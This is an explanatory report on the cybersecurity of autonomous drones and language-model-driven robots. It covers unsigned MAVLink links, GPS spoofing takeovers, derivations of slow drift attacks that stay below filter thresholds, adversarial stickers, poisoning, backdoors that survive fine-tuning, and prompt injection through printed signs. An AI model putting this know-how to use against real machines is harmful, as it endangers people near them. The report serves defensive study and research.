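# Cybersecurity of AI-enabled autonomous robots and aircraft, and who holds the skills to secure them

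## How autonomous robots and aircraft work, and where they can be attacked

An autonomous system is a robot, drone or aircraft that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person steering it. Examples include warehouse carts that find their own way between shelves, camera drones that fly along power lines, and household robots that take spoken requests. Many of these systems contain learned components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an object detector or a language model that plans tasks. An intruder who breaks into one of these machines can read or destroy files, as on an office computer, but can also make the machine move or stop it at the wrong moment.

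*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the common modern design for such machines, which has three layers. A perception layer turns raw sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, a planning layer turns that picture into waypoints, and a control layer turns the waypoints into motor commands. Each layer can use classical or learned methods. For example, a route planner may be a graph search that a programmer could trace by hand, or a neural network that learned by trial and error.

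The choice between conventional and learned parts matters for security because they fail differently. A weakness in a conventional part is an engineering mistake, such as a missing password check, that an engineer can usually locate and correct. When a learned part has a weakness, it is in the trained model rather than in any single line of code.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed something in or take something out. Which points deserve attention depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. For example, a drone needs different precautions against a thief who can work on it directly than against a stranger nearby with a radio.

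### One inspection flight

Suppose an electricity company sends a small drone to photograph insulators. The drone runs PX4, an open-source autopilot that manufacturers build into commercial aircraft, and carries inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, along with a compass, a barometer, a satellite-navigation receiver and cameras. An attacker rarely needs to break into any of these devices, because changing the signals they receive is enough. Jamming drowns out the positioning signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Spoofing exploits a conventional weakness, since an ordinary civilian receiver cannot reliably tell who transmitted a signal. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, a paper by Sheh, Geappen and Harriss led by the US standards institute NIST, describes how the drone can record its data under the wrong location and pass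 the false record into the owner's systems, which is less noticeable than a crash.

The readings go to the state estimator, the software that combines them into a best guess of position, speed and attitude (tilt and heading). PX4's estimator is conventional code. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next state from the inertial sensors and corrects the prediction with measurements from the others. It accepts satellite data only after the signal has passed quality checks for ten seconds. By default, these include a minimum of six satellites and an estimated horizontal error below 3 metres. A forger with a clean enough signal could pass, since the checks test the quality of a fix and do little to verify its origin. PX4 also has fault detection that compares satellite positions with the drone's other evidence. At start-up, however, there is no other evidence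 to compare, so a false position stands until a person notices the drone in the wrong place on the map.

Computer vision introduces learned components. On a PX4 drone, it typically runs on a second machine, a companion computer that uses Linux. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2021) described a commercial drone, the Skydio 2, with six navigation cameras and nine deep neural networks for flying itself around obstacles. An attacker can target such a network with an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a learned component give a wrong answer, such as a road sign with small stickers that make a vision system misread it. The attacker can also start much earlier by poisoning the model, which means tampering with it or its training data so that it misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears, such as a certain symbol on a pylon, the tampering has created a backdoor.

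Even the detector depends on conventional software. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) note in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a US workshop series, that researchers have found ordinary software flaws in the image-processing libraries that these networks use. An attacker could exploit these flaws to alter camera data or run their own code.

The planner uses the estimated position, the obstacles and the mission to produce a path. An attacker can manipulate it by uploading a different mission, which is a conventional break-in, or by supplying false obstacles through the detector. The flight controller then compares where the drone is with where it should be and calculates a correction, and what PX4 calls a mixer converts "turn right" into a command for each motor. Both steps use classical mathematics, and an attacker seldom has to tamper with them. For example, if the estimator reports a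 position 50 metres too far east, a controller that is working correctly will fly the drone 50 metres too far west.

The radio link gives an attacker the most control for the least effort. PX4 drones exchange messages with the ground using a protocol called MAVLink, which by default does not verify who sent them. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, any device that can reach an unsecured link can change flight settings, replace the mission, switch off the motors or open a command shell on the autopilot. (The equivalent on the Linux companion computer is root access, meaning full administrative control.) The weakness has a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability. *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and classes it as missing authentication.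 PX4 can address this by signing messages with a secret key, but someone has to turn signing on. Until then, anyone who can reach the link can install their own key and lock out the rightful ground station.

That ground station is usually a laptop or tablet, as vulnerable to malware and stolen passwords as any other. When signing is on, it also holds the shared key, so whoever controls it can sign any command. The ground station connects to the fleet's cloud service, where one conventional security mistake can expose every machine at once. NVD's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* reports that the phone apps for Yarbo yard robots contained the same login details for all users and devices, which gave access to the servers that carry live telemetry for the company's entire global fleet.

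The last point of attack is the software update. The security firm IOActive (2026) examined a window-cleaning robot that accepted any replacement firmware (the machine's built-in software) over an unencrypted connection and without a cryptographic check. A drone with the same flaw would install a tampered object detector or a tampered motor driver. Across the whole flight, only the vision stage depends on a learned component, and most of the attack routes are conventional.

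### A robot that takes spoken orders, and an airliner

A robot driven by a language model is organized differently. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that converses with people, plans tasks of several steps and calls tools such as web search. It then hands the movement to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. This second model can combine perception, planning and much of control in one learned component, with no written plan in between for anyone to inspect.

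Robots built on foundation models have a larger attack surface than older ones. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve places where an attacker can first gain access, from training data to the stop function. Older robots took structured goals and sensor readings through fixed interfaces. Newer ones may also read signs in the room, web pages, their own stored history and messages from other robots, and any of that text can affect how the robot moves.

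Two attacks exploit this. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it do something its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is text, speech or an image from an unauthorised source that a language model takes as an instruction. Liu and colleagues give the example of a printed sign. The camera reads the sign correctly, and the words may be harmless in themselves, but the model wrongly takes them as an instruction.

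Topcu and colleagues observe that certification is complicated and costly even for airliners, where the operating environment can be narrow and people handle the exceptional situations. An airliner flies with a trained crew under air traffic control. The robot has no such crew or controlled environment, and may work in a kitchen among people who have never read its manual.

Update cycles differ just as much. Google DeepMind (2026) released the robot reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on April 14 and its successor fifteen weeks later, in July, along with a smaller movement model. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the smaller model adapts to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. A certification procedure that takes years cannot keep up with new models every few months. Topcu and colleagues left open when an update to a learning system should require recertifying the machine,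 its human operators, or both together.

### What machine learning adds and what it leaves alone

A conventional controller has a specification, so engineers can check the code against it, sometimes by mathematical proof. A neural network that recognizes pylons has no complete specification, because nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that counts as a pylon. Topcu and colleagues conclude that engineers may be able to formally verify an autonomous system's control module, but can only gather statistical evidence about neural-network perception. Perception is even harder to verify because its inputs come from an environment that changes without warning and may include people who want the machine to fail.

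Learned components also bring in other people's data and models. A firm that buys a trained model cannot rule out a backdoor by watching the model perform well, because a good backdoor is designed to preserve normal performance, as Liu and colleagues point out.

If a vehicle fails to detect a certain object on the road, the developer can add examples of that object and retrain the model. But if the model is opaque, Sheh and colleagues argue, it can be impossible to know what other objects it still misses or whether the retraining created new errors elsewhere. Because a fleet shares one "driver", the equivalent of taking away a bad driver's licence is to ground every machine, which they consider unworkable. They add that staff who are used to odd behaviour from an AI system stop asking about it, so an intruder's activity can go unnoticed.

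Robots also still have older kinds of security flaws. In May 2026, SecurityWeek reported one in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms. A network service passed whatever text it received to the operating system, so anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. The flaw did not involve machine learning, and the company fixed it with a conventional software update, which owners have to install.

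Installing updates everywhere is difficult. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, cite autonomous vehicles with 70 to 100 control computers and software from numerous companies, all of which must be kept up to date. Factory arms are part of operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment, and a plant may have to halt production to update them.

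### When safety and security pull apart

Safety is freedom from accidental harm, and security is protection against deliberate interference. One measure often serves both, but the two can conflict, as they do in a drone's emergency cut-off. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, flight termination shuts down all the controllers, can release a parachute, and cannot be undone until someone restarts the vehicle. For safety, it should be easy to trigger, so that whoever first sees the drone heading for a crowd can end the flight. On an unsecured link, though, any stranger in radio range could also use it to bring the drone down.

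Signing commands keeps strangers out, but a ground station that has lost its key can no longer send a valid command over that link. PX4 deliberately offers no software method for recovering the key, since an attacker could use it too. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* also lists a few safety-critical messages that the autopilot accepts unsigned. These include warnings of nearby aircraft, because the receivers that produce the warnings generally cannot sign them. To limit the danger of warnings about aircraft that don't exist, PX4 accepts unsigned warnings only on a connection set up for such a receiver.

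Robot middleware, most often ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), carries messages between a robot's parts. Warehouse robots from the Danish firm Mobile Industrial Robots exposed interfaces to the older ROS without requiring a login, so an attacker could take control of a robot. According to the company's *PSA-004*, the emergency stop was unaffected because a separate safety controller ran it. However, *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on that controller, which an intruder on the robot's internal network could use to disable the stop.

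### Who builds, installs, owns and flies

The developer designs the machine, its software or its model. Skydio, for example, makes a drone with an onboard AI processor and six navigation cameras. The integrator installs the machine and connects it to a customer's site and network. A contractor that connects PX4 drones to the electricity company's systems would be an integrator. The deployer puts the machine to use and is responsible for its use. Sheh and colleagues describe police and other emergency services that keep drones in rooftop pods and launch them towards incidents. A police department that does this is a deployer. The operator is the person or unit that runs the machine from day to day, such as the department's drone team.

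Responsibility for security tends to pass down this line of parties, whatever the law requires of each. PX4 leaves its radio protocol unsecured by default to make development easier, and explicitly assigns the job of securing it to the integrator. But Sheh and colleagues report that outside closely integrated sectors such as defence, deployers often never receive the information they need about a machine's autonomy, and even the vendor may not know what AI its product contains. The deployer's IT department may also be unable to manage the onboard computers with its usual tools.

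### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Which deceptions are possible in principle, and which can a detector never catch? |
| Experiments | Does an attack work on a given machine under stated conditions? |
| Product audits, some by red teams (groups that attack a system on request to find its weaknesses) | Do machines on sale contain the flaw? |
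| CVE records | Which flaws have people found and disclosed? |
| Incident records | What have attackers done outside the laboratory? |
| Defence trials | How far does a protection reduce successful attacks, and at what cost? |
| Surveys | What do developers and users report knowing and doing? |
| Laws and standards | Who has to do what? |

How severe a flaw is, how often attackers exploit it and how much researchers study it are separate questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The Universal Robots flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, yet TechRadar reported that CISA knew of no public exploitation when the flaw was disclosed. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve cameras and other sensors and only 2 involve a robot's memory and background documents. Their survey treats these counts as a measure of what researchers have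 chosen to study, not of how often attackers use either route.

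## What theory shows about deceiving sensors and learned models

Mathematics can show, without an experiment, that a given false signal will pass a given check, or that no check of a certain kind could catch it. Each result depends on a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker, so this section states those assumptions first.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker may want to crash a machine, divert it, stop it or spy through it, and some of these goals are much easier to achieve than others. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models an attacker with a modest goal, which is to make a drone's software overestimate its clearance as it nears an obstacle. The attacker does this by shifting the drone's apparent position away from the obstacle. A small shift could be enough, while luring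 the drone to a different landing site takes a large one. The modeled shift builds up gradually because a realistic spoofer cannot move a position fix by an arbitrary amount at once.

Attackers also differ in knowledge and access. Liu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only talk to a robot, move objects around it or observe its outputs, from white-box attackers, who have the model's weights or training data. Grey-box attackers know part of the design. A system-level attacker can also reach network links, passwords or messages between robots. The knowledge an attack needs depends on the sensor. According to *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), an attacker who falsifies camera images must know the drone's dynamics to stay hidden. A slow satellite-navigation attack, derived below, does not require this knowledge.

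Surveys also differ in how they sort attacks. Neupane and colleagues sorted them in 2023 by the layer they affect: perception, planning or control. Liu and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, sort them by the first boundary the attacker crosses, so a backdoor planted during training is a supply-chain attack even if the trigger later arrives through the camera. This helps in choosing a defence, because the best place to stop an attack is often well before the point where it does damage. They group twelve attack surfaces into five layers, and one record can count under several surfaces.

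| Layer | Attack surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, training data, components | 16 | 12 |
| External input | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| | Signs, labels and screens in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| | Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| | World state, including position | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
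| | Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| | Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, networks, cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| | Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Movement and stopping | 5 | 18 |

Three quarters of the defence records cover the point where a decision becomes a command. A last barrier there is sensible, but checking actions one at a time can miss a false memory or forged position that makes each action look reasonable. Middleware and networks have the fewest defences relative to attacks, although this category includes the unsigned drone links and open robot interfaces described earlier. The count for world state is low partly because the survey covers robots built on foundation models, while most research on deceiving a position estimate concerns conventional filters.

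### How a slow drift gets past a filter

For example, a filter might track a hovering drone's position along one line. At each step, the filter predicts a position, receives a measurement and computes the residual (the measurement minus the prediction). It then moves its estimate by a fraction K of the residual, where K is called the gain. An alarm sounds if the residual exceeds a threshold T.

Now a spoofer moves the false position by d metres at every step. The filter closes a fraction K of the gap, and the spoofer opens it again by d:

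next residual = (1 − K) × residual + d

The residual rises towards d/K, where the two effects balance, without overshooting. A drift below K × T therefore never raises the alarm.

With K = 0.2 and T = 6 m, the limit is 1.2 m per step. At that rate, the residual grows from 1.2 m to 2.16 m to 2.93 m and approaches 6 m. After 60 steps, the false measurement is 72 m off and the estimate, which trails it by 4.8 m, is about 67 m off. A drone ordered to hold still would therefore end up about 67 m from its post, in the direction opposite to the false drift. A single jump of 72 m would have set off the alarm immediately.

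The derivation assumes a steady gain. *SSD* (2025), a paper on backdoors in drone navigation, supports this assumption for inertial navigation, where engineers usually fix the noise settings in advance and the gain settles quickly. It also reports that the same false signal disturbs the position more during manoeuvres than in straight flight, so the figures for a hovering drone do not apply to a turning one.

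Murguia and Ruths (2017) show in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that, in general, an attacker who holds the residual at the threshold adds up to K × T of error at each step. In their example, a chemical reactor, old errors die away, so the total stays bounded. A position error does not die away by itself, so in the drone's case the total can grow without limit. According to *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the critical test of a system's vulnerability is whether a hidden attacker's error stays bounded.

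### Noise, memory and a second sensor

Real residuals fluctuate even without an attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains that the usual noise model puts no upper limit on the noise, so every threshold produces some false alarms, and the designer has to choose how many to accept. Suppose the 6 m threshold gives false alarms on 1% of readings, which implies a typical fluctuation of about 2.3 m. A drift of 1.2 m per step would then raise the alarm on about half of all readings, and a drift of 0.6 m on about 10%. At 0.1 m per step, the alarm rate is about 1.2%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal 1%, but the attacker needs more than eleven minutes at one reading per second to gain 67 m.

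A better-informed attacker, who sees the true measurements and knows the filter, can cancel the noise and use the full 1.2 m. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes another method, reversing the sign of every residual. The reversed residuals have the same distribution as the real ones, so an alarm based only on their size goes off no more often than before.

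A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up the squared residuals and subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, so that small persistent deviations build up. Murguia and Ruths show that it reduces the effect a hidden attacker can have by a factor of √(α/b), where α is the one-reading threshold on the squared, noise-scaled residual and b is the allowance. In the drone example the factor is about 2.6, so the permitted drift falls from 1.2 m to roughly 0.47 m per step, and the false position is 28 m off after 60 steps instead of 72 m. The attacker also has to know the running total when the attack starts, which is hard to learn from outside. The drawback is delay. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) points out that methods that wait for enough samples can recognise a slow drift too late for a timely response.

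A false satellite signal cannot affect an inertial sensor, but Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) prove in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that the sensor can still fail to reveal the attack. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a steady speed produces neither, which is why a passenger on a smooth train cannot feel how fast it is going. If the false position drifts at a constant velocity C, the drone soon drifts at the same speed in the opposite direction, while its instruments show a normal flight along the planned path. The residual in the one-line filter above stayed at d/K because that filter treated the drone as stationary. A full filter also estimates velocity, so its estimate comes to include the drift and the residual fades.

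The proof requires a drone whose control loop is incrementally exponentially stable. This means that two copies of the system, started in different states and given the same inputs, converge:

difference after k steps ≤ κ × initial difference × λ^(−k), with λ greater than 1

The only trace of the attack is the brief mismatch at the start. Because this mismatch shrinks geometrically, the total evidence available to any detector is finite even if the attack never ends, and its upper bound is proportional to the square of the drift speed. Halving the speed therefore cuts the bound to a quarter but doubles the time needed to move the drone a given distance off course. The attacker needs no model of the drone. In simulation, a drift of 0.05 m per second took a drone 10 m from its intended endpoint, and over 5,000 runs two standard detectors raised alarms about as often as they did without an attack.

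The proof covers only drones that navigate by satellite and inertial sensors, and its flight equations omit air resistance, which would vary with the drone's true speed. A downward-facing camera that measures motion over the ground could supply the missing information.

That camera has to be independent of the false signal. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) examines receivers that keep time by satellite and check the signal against a clock that the same signal corrects. A slow enough attack shifts the clock too, and without further assumptions the hidden error has no finite limit. In one recorded attack, the receiver accepted an error of 1.01 milliseconds, and a cumulative test using the clock would have raised an alarm only when the error reached about 0.99 milliseconds. A separate consistency check would have raised one minutes before the spoofer took over the receiver.

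Groups of drones have the same problem. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends research on swarms that detect spoofing by comparing observations. But if a spoofer shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct, so no test based on those distances alone can detect the spoofing. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, state this formally and calculate what an outside reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, would add.

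If the reference drifts at up to γ, the detector has to accept that much drift as normal. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another γ of the attack's drift. If the attack starts a quarter of the way through the observation period, the slowest attack drift the detector can catch is 2γ/(1 − 0.25), or about 2.67γ. In simulation, the limit was 2.66γ plus 1.3 cm per second for noise, so with a reference that drifts by 1 cm per second, an attack slower than about 4 cm per second would go undetected.

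Park and Yoo also ran a purpose-built monitor of each drone's own filter on the recorded data. It caught every simulated attack at 2 to 20 cm per second, while the autopilot's built-in checks raised no alarm. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which guarantees concealment only below a speed that depends on the machine's noise and filter. Keeping the formation intact is also hard for the attacker, since a single transmitter can do it exactly for at most nine receivers. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting the attack from the transmitter's direction, which differs from drone to drone when the source is nearby.

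### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Deceiving a learned component calls for different mathematics. Let f be the trained model, x a camera image, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make L small. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make L large:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

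Here δ is the change to the image, and ε limits its size, for example by capping how far any pixel may move.

A toy example shows how small changes to an image can fool a detector. The detector takes 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each by +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a pylon if the sum is above zero. Suppose the sum for one photograph is 3. If every pixel changes by 0.04 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.04. If an attacker changes every pixel by the same 0.04 but chooses each direction to lower the sum, it falls by 4 to −1, and the detector no longer reports the pylon. Real networks are more complex, but they often respond to small changes enough like a simple sum for this reasoning to apply.

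The attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. A white-box attacker can calculate this from the model's weights. A black-box attacker can estimate it from many queries, or work out the change on another model and hope that it transfers. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes that such attacks carry over between model designs.

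A sticker on a pylon must work from wherever the drone happens to see it, so the attacker maximises an average:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, δ)), y)

Each t is one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting, and t(x, δ) is the picture the camera would take of the scene with the sticker in place. The limit on δ also changes, so that the attacker may alter the sticker's area as much as the printer allows, but nothing outside it. An attack that does well on average can still fail at particular angles, and the average covers only the conditions the attacker included, so tests with printed objects matter.

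Liu and colleagues describe how a disturbance in a moving robot's camera image changes its action, which changes its viewpoint and therefore the next image it acts on. An attacker can therefore optimise the disturbance to drive the robot away from its planned path over many steps, which may not require an obvious mistake in any single frame. A large error in one frame may do no harm if the robot corrects it over the next few frames.

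### Poisoning and backdoors in the same notation

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Given a dataset D, training looks for the θ with the smallest total loss. A poisoner adds a small set of examples P and chooses them so that the model trained on D and P together does badly on inputs the attacker cares about:

maximise L(f_θ(x), y) on the chosen inputs, where θ is the result of training on D + P

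This is harder than altering an image because each candidate P in principle requires a new round of training, so in practice attackers approximate. But they need no access to the machine once it is in use.

A backdoor has two aims, which an attacker who controls training can combine:

minimise the average of L(f_θ(x), y) + the average of L(f_θ(x with trigger), target)

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second ties the trigger to the output the attacker wants. An acceptance test on ordinary images measures only the first term. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to search an enormous number of candidates to measure the second. Liu and colleagues report triggers that are a word, an object in the room or a particular state of the robot. They also report one backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning by the buyer.

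Some newer robots use a world model, a learned component that predicts the results of the robot's possible actions. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor in a world model can reinforce itself. The attacker plants the backdoor in the training data. It stays inactive through testing, and an ordinary-looking object later activates it. The model then makes a false prediction or produces a harmful action, and the robot stores the result as legitimate experience. If developers use the poisoned model to generate training data for other robots, it can contaminate many that were never exposed to the original attack.

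### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof about one input. For an image x and a radius r, it guarantees that f(x + δ) gives the same answer as f(x) for every change δ no larger than r. In the toy detector, a change of r per pixel can move the sum by at most 100r, so a photograph with a sum of 3 is safe for any r below 0.03. This proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet, so it is a much stronger result than passing a test against known attacks.

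However, the guarantee means only that the answer stays the same under changes within the limit. The original answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover changes outside the limit, such as a sticker that completely alters a few hundred pixels.

Certificates have further limits over a whole flight. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 18,000 in ten minutes. If certificates cover 99% of them, 180 remain unprotected, and an attacker may be able to influence when those occur. A certificate for a component that outputs a number, such as a steering correction, usually limits the error without removing it. An error of 5 cm per frame, always to the left, adds up to 30 m after 600 frames if nothing corrects it. As with spoofing, each step is small enough to pass a check, but the total is not. Once the drone has left its planned route, it photographs different scenes, so certificates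 computed for that route no longer apply.

Liu and colleagues list certificates for whole trajectories as an open problem. Such a proof would have to bound every position the machine could reach under attack, which requires a model of its motion and surroundings as well as of its network. Using a learned world model to predict those positions would be circular because that model could itself be compromised, and Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that this can make a dangerous action appear certified.

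### Attackers and defenders as players in a game

The results so far treat the attack as fixed, whereas game theory also models how the attacker chooses it. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic game as having two players, a set of actions for each, and a number for how much each player values every outcome. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Zhu, Rass and colleagues recommend game theory because perfect security is unaffordable or impossible, and a game shows where limited effort does the most good.

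Suppose a drone team has time to check either the radio link or the navigation system before each flight, but not both. An attack on the checked part fails, while an attack on the unchecked part causes a loss of 10 units for the link or 4 for navigation. If the team always checked the link, the attacker would always choose navigation. The team's best plan is to check the link on a random 71% of flights, which holds the expected loss to about 2.9 whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best plan is to attack navigation 71% of the time. The link is the more valuable target but attracts fewer attacks because the team guards it more often, so a low number of attacks on a part is poor evidence that it needs no protection.

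That result depends on the loss estimates. If a successful attack on the link would actually cause a loss of 30, the team's plan allows an expected loss of 8.6, whereas a plan based on the correct figure would limit it to 3.5. The game also assumes that the team has listed every possible attack. A third route, such as the cloud service, would invalidate both percentages. An attacker who acts out of curiosity, or who owns only one kind of transmitter, may not follow the predicted strategy. The team's plan would still limit its expected loss, so the advice to the defender is more reliable than the prediction of the attacker's behavior. Zhu and colleagues point to extensions with uncertainty and learning, which relax some of these assumptions but require more estimates.

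Signalling games apply the same reasoning to a single message. The receiver must decide whether to act on it without knowing whether the sender is genuine. Zhu and colleagues use such a game to design a mechanism that rejects an input when the possible physical damage is too high. Suppose obeying a false landing command would cause a loss of 500 units and ignoring a genuine one a loss of 2. If 1% of such commands are false, obeying carries an expected loss of 5, so the drone should ask for confirmation. If only 0.1% are false, the expected loss is 0.5 and it should obey. The right decision depends on how common attacks are, which the game takes as an input.

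Many security decisions need no game at all. Signing a drone's radio messages, for example, keeps strangers out whatever strategy they follow.

### What the mathematics leaves open

A theorem shows what follows if its conditions hold, but it does not show how often they hold. The slow drift works only if the attacker captures the receiver without a visible jump, keeps the signal aligned with a moving target, and stays in range for minutes. The drone must also lack a camera or other sensor that would reveal its true speed. If these four conditions each held on nine flights out of ten, independently, all four would hold on about two thirds of flights. The real proportions cannot be calculated from the equations, but spoofing trials can measure some of them for the aircraft models and places tested.

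A proof that an attack is possible also does not show that anyone would choose it. Someone who can reach an unsigned MAVLink connection can command the drone directly, and has little reason to spend ten minutes gradually shifting its position estimate. The gradual attack appeals to an attacker who cannot get into the link, or who wants the owner to believe that nothing happened. An attacker who succeeds in deceiving the owner also leaves the fewest traces, so even a good incident record would tend to undercount such attacks.

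## Experiments on sensors, navigation and machine vision

Experiments can test the assumptions behind the equations, such as that an attacker can capture a receiver without a visible jump, or print a pattern that still works in sunlight. How much a result proves depends on where the test took place. A simulation feeds false numbers into software, a shielded room adds real radio waves or light, and a flight adds wind, distance and motion.

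An experiment's result also depends on what the experimenters counted as success. The most informative tests are closed-loop ones, in which the machine acts on the false input and the experimenters measure its path instead of counting wrong labels.

### How a false signal takes over a receiver

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Each satellite transmits its own repeating code. The receiver shifts a stored copy of that code until it matches the incoming signal, and a tracking loop then keeps the two aligned. The civilian codes are public, so a transmitter on the ground can also produce them.

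Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a takeover in *Drone Hack*, their account of trials by the University of Texas:

1. The spoofer receives the genuine signals and generates counterfeits that match them to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. At first it transmits them too weakly for the receiver to notice.
2. It raises the power until the counterfeits are slightly stronger than the genuine signals, and the tracking loops lock on to them. The position does not jump, because both sets of signals still give nearly the same answer.
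3. It slowly shifts the timing of the counterfeits, and the tracking loops follow.
4. The capture is complete when every counterfeit has moved 2 microseconds away from its genuine counterpart (about 600 metres at the speed of light) or is ten times as powerful.

The drone's autopilot then steers it off course by correcting for a movement that never happened. How fast the false position can drift without raising an alarm depends on the filter, as the earlier drift formula showed.

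A less careful attacker can skip the alignment and jam the receiver until it loses the satellites. When the receiver searches again, it finds the false signals first. This is easier, but the position may jump, which the drone could detect. Another shortcut, called meaconing, is to rebroadcast genuine signals from a different place or time.

### The Texas trials

On June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the Texas team tried the aligned takeover on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a rotorcraft about 1.5 metres long, similar to those police forces used. Its extended Kalman filter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

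The spoofer captured the receiver immediately. When the false position drifted one way, the drone flew the other way. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. In the last three captures, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot made it descend. Shepard and colleagues report several captures but not the total number of attempts, so the trials do not give a success rate.

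The forced descent is surprising because the Hornet Mini measured its height with the altimeter, not GPS. However, its filter used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and this was enough to pull the estimate away from the true height despite the altimeter readings.

The trials also showed that the attacker had little control over the drone after capturing its receiver. Capturing the receiver breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, so the attacker has to supply that feedback instead. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, predicting how its autopilot will react and guessing where it is trying to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that a spoofer can easily make a drone crash but has great difficulty steering it precisely.

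Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) developed the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They consider a drone captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. They distinguish covert attacks, which try to evade detection by the receiver and the state estimator, from overt attacks, which do not. In their field test, they captured a rotorcraft and achieved what they call rudimentary control of it, and the test ended in a crash.

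Accounts of the 2012 equipment differ on cost and distance. A press report quoted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory puts the device's cost at around $1,000 and the distance at one kilometre, but the team's own article gives 620 metres. The Daily Texan's *UT research team developed software to hack into GPS-enabled devices* (2012) puts the attack hardware at $2,000. The total budget was about $100,000, most of it spent on the drone and its pilot. The parts were cheap by either account, but the software took four years to write.

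### Satellite spoofing since then

Ten years later, off-the-shelf drones were still vulnerable to GPS spoofing. For *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) built a signal generator that a person can steer with a keyboard or joystick. They tested it over the air in a controlled chamber on DJI and Autel drones, which accepted the false signals. As in Texas, taking full control required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

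Open-air tests are rare because transmitting on satellite frequencies is usually illegal and can mislead bystanders. The main exception is Jammertest, an annual event that several Norwegian public agencies organise in the village of Bleik. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that a receiver at the 2024 event accepted a false time and place, then returned to normal soon after the spoofing stopped.

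The transmission log in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) records jammers transmitting at about 50 watts and some spoofing at far lower power. In one spoofing run, the organisers raised the power in steps from less than a millionth of a watt to about a third of a watt, which lets participants find the level at which the spoofing defeats their receivers.

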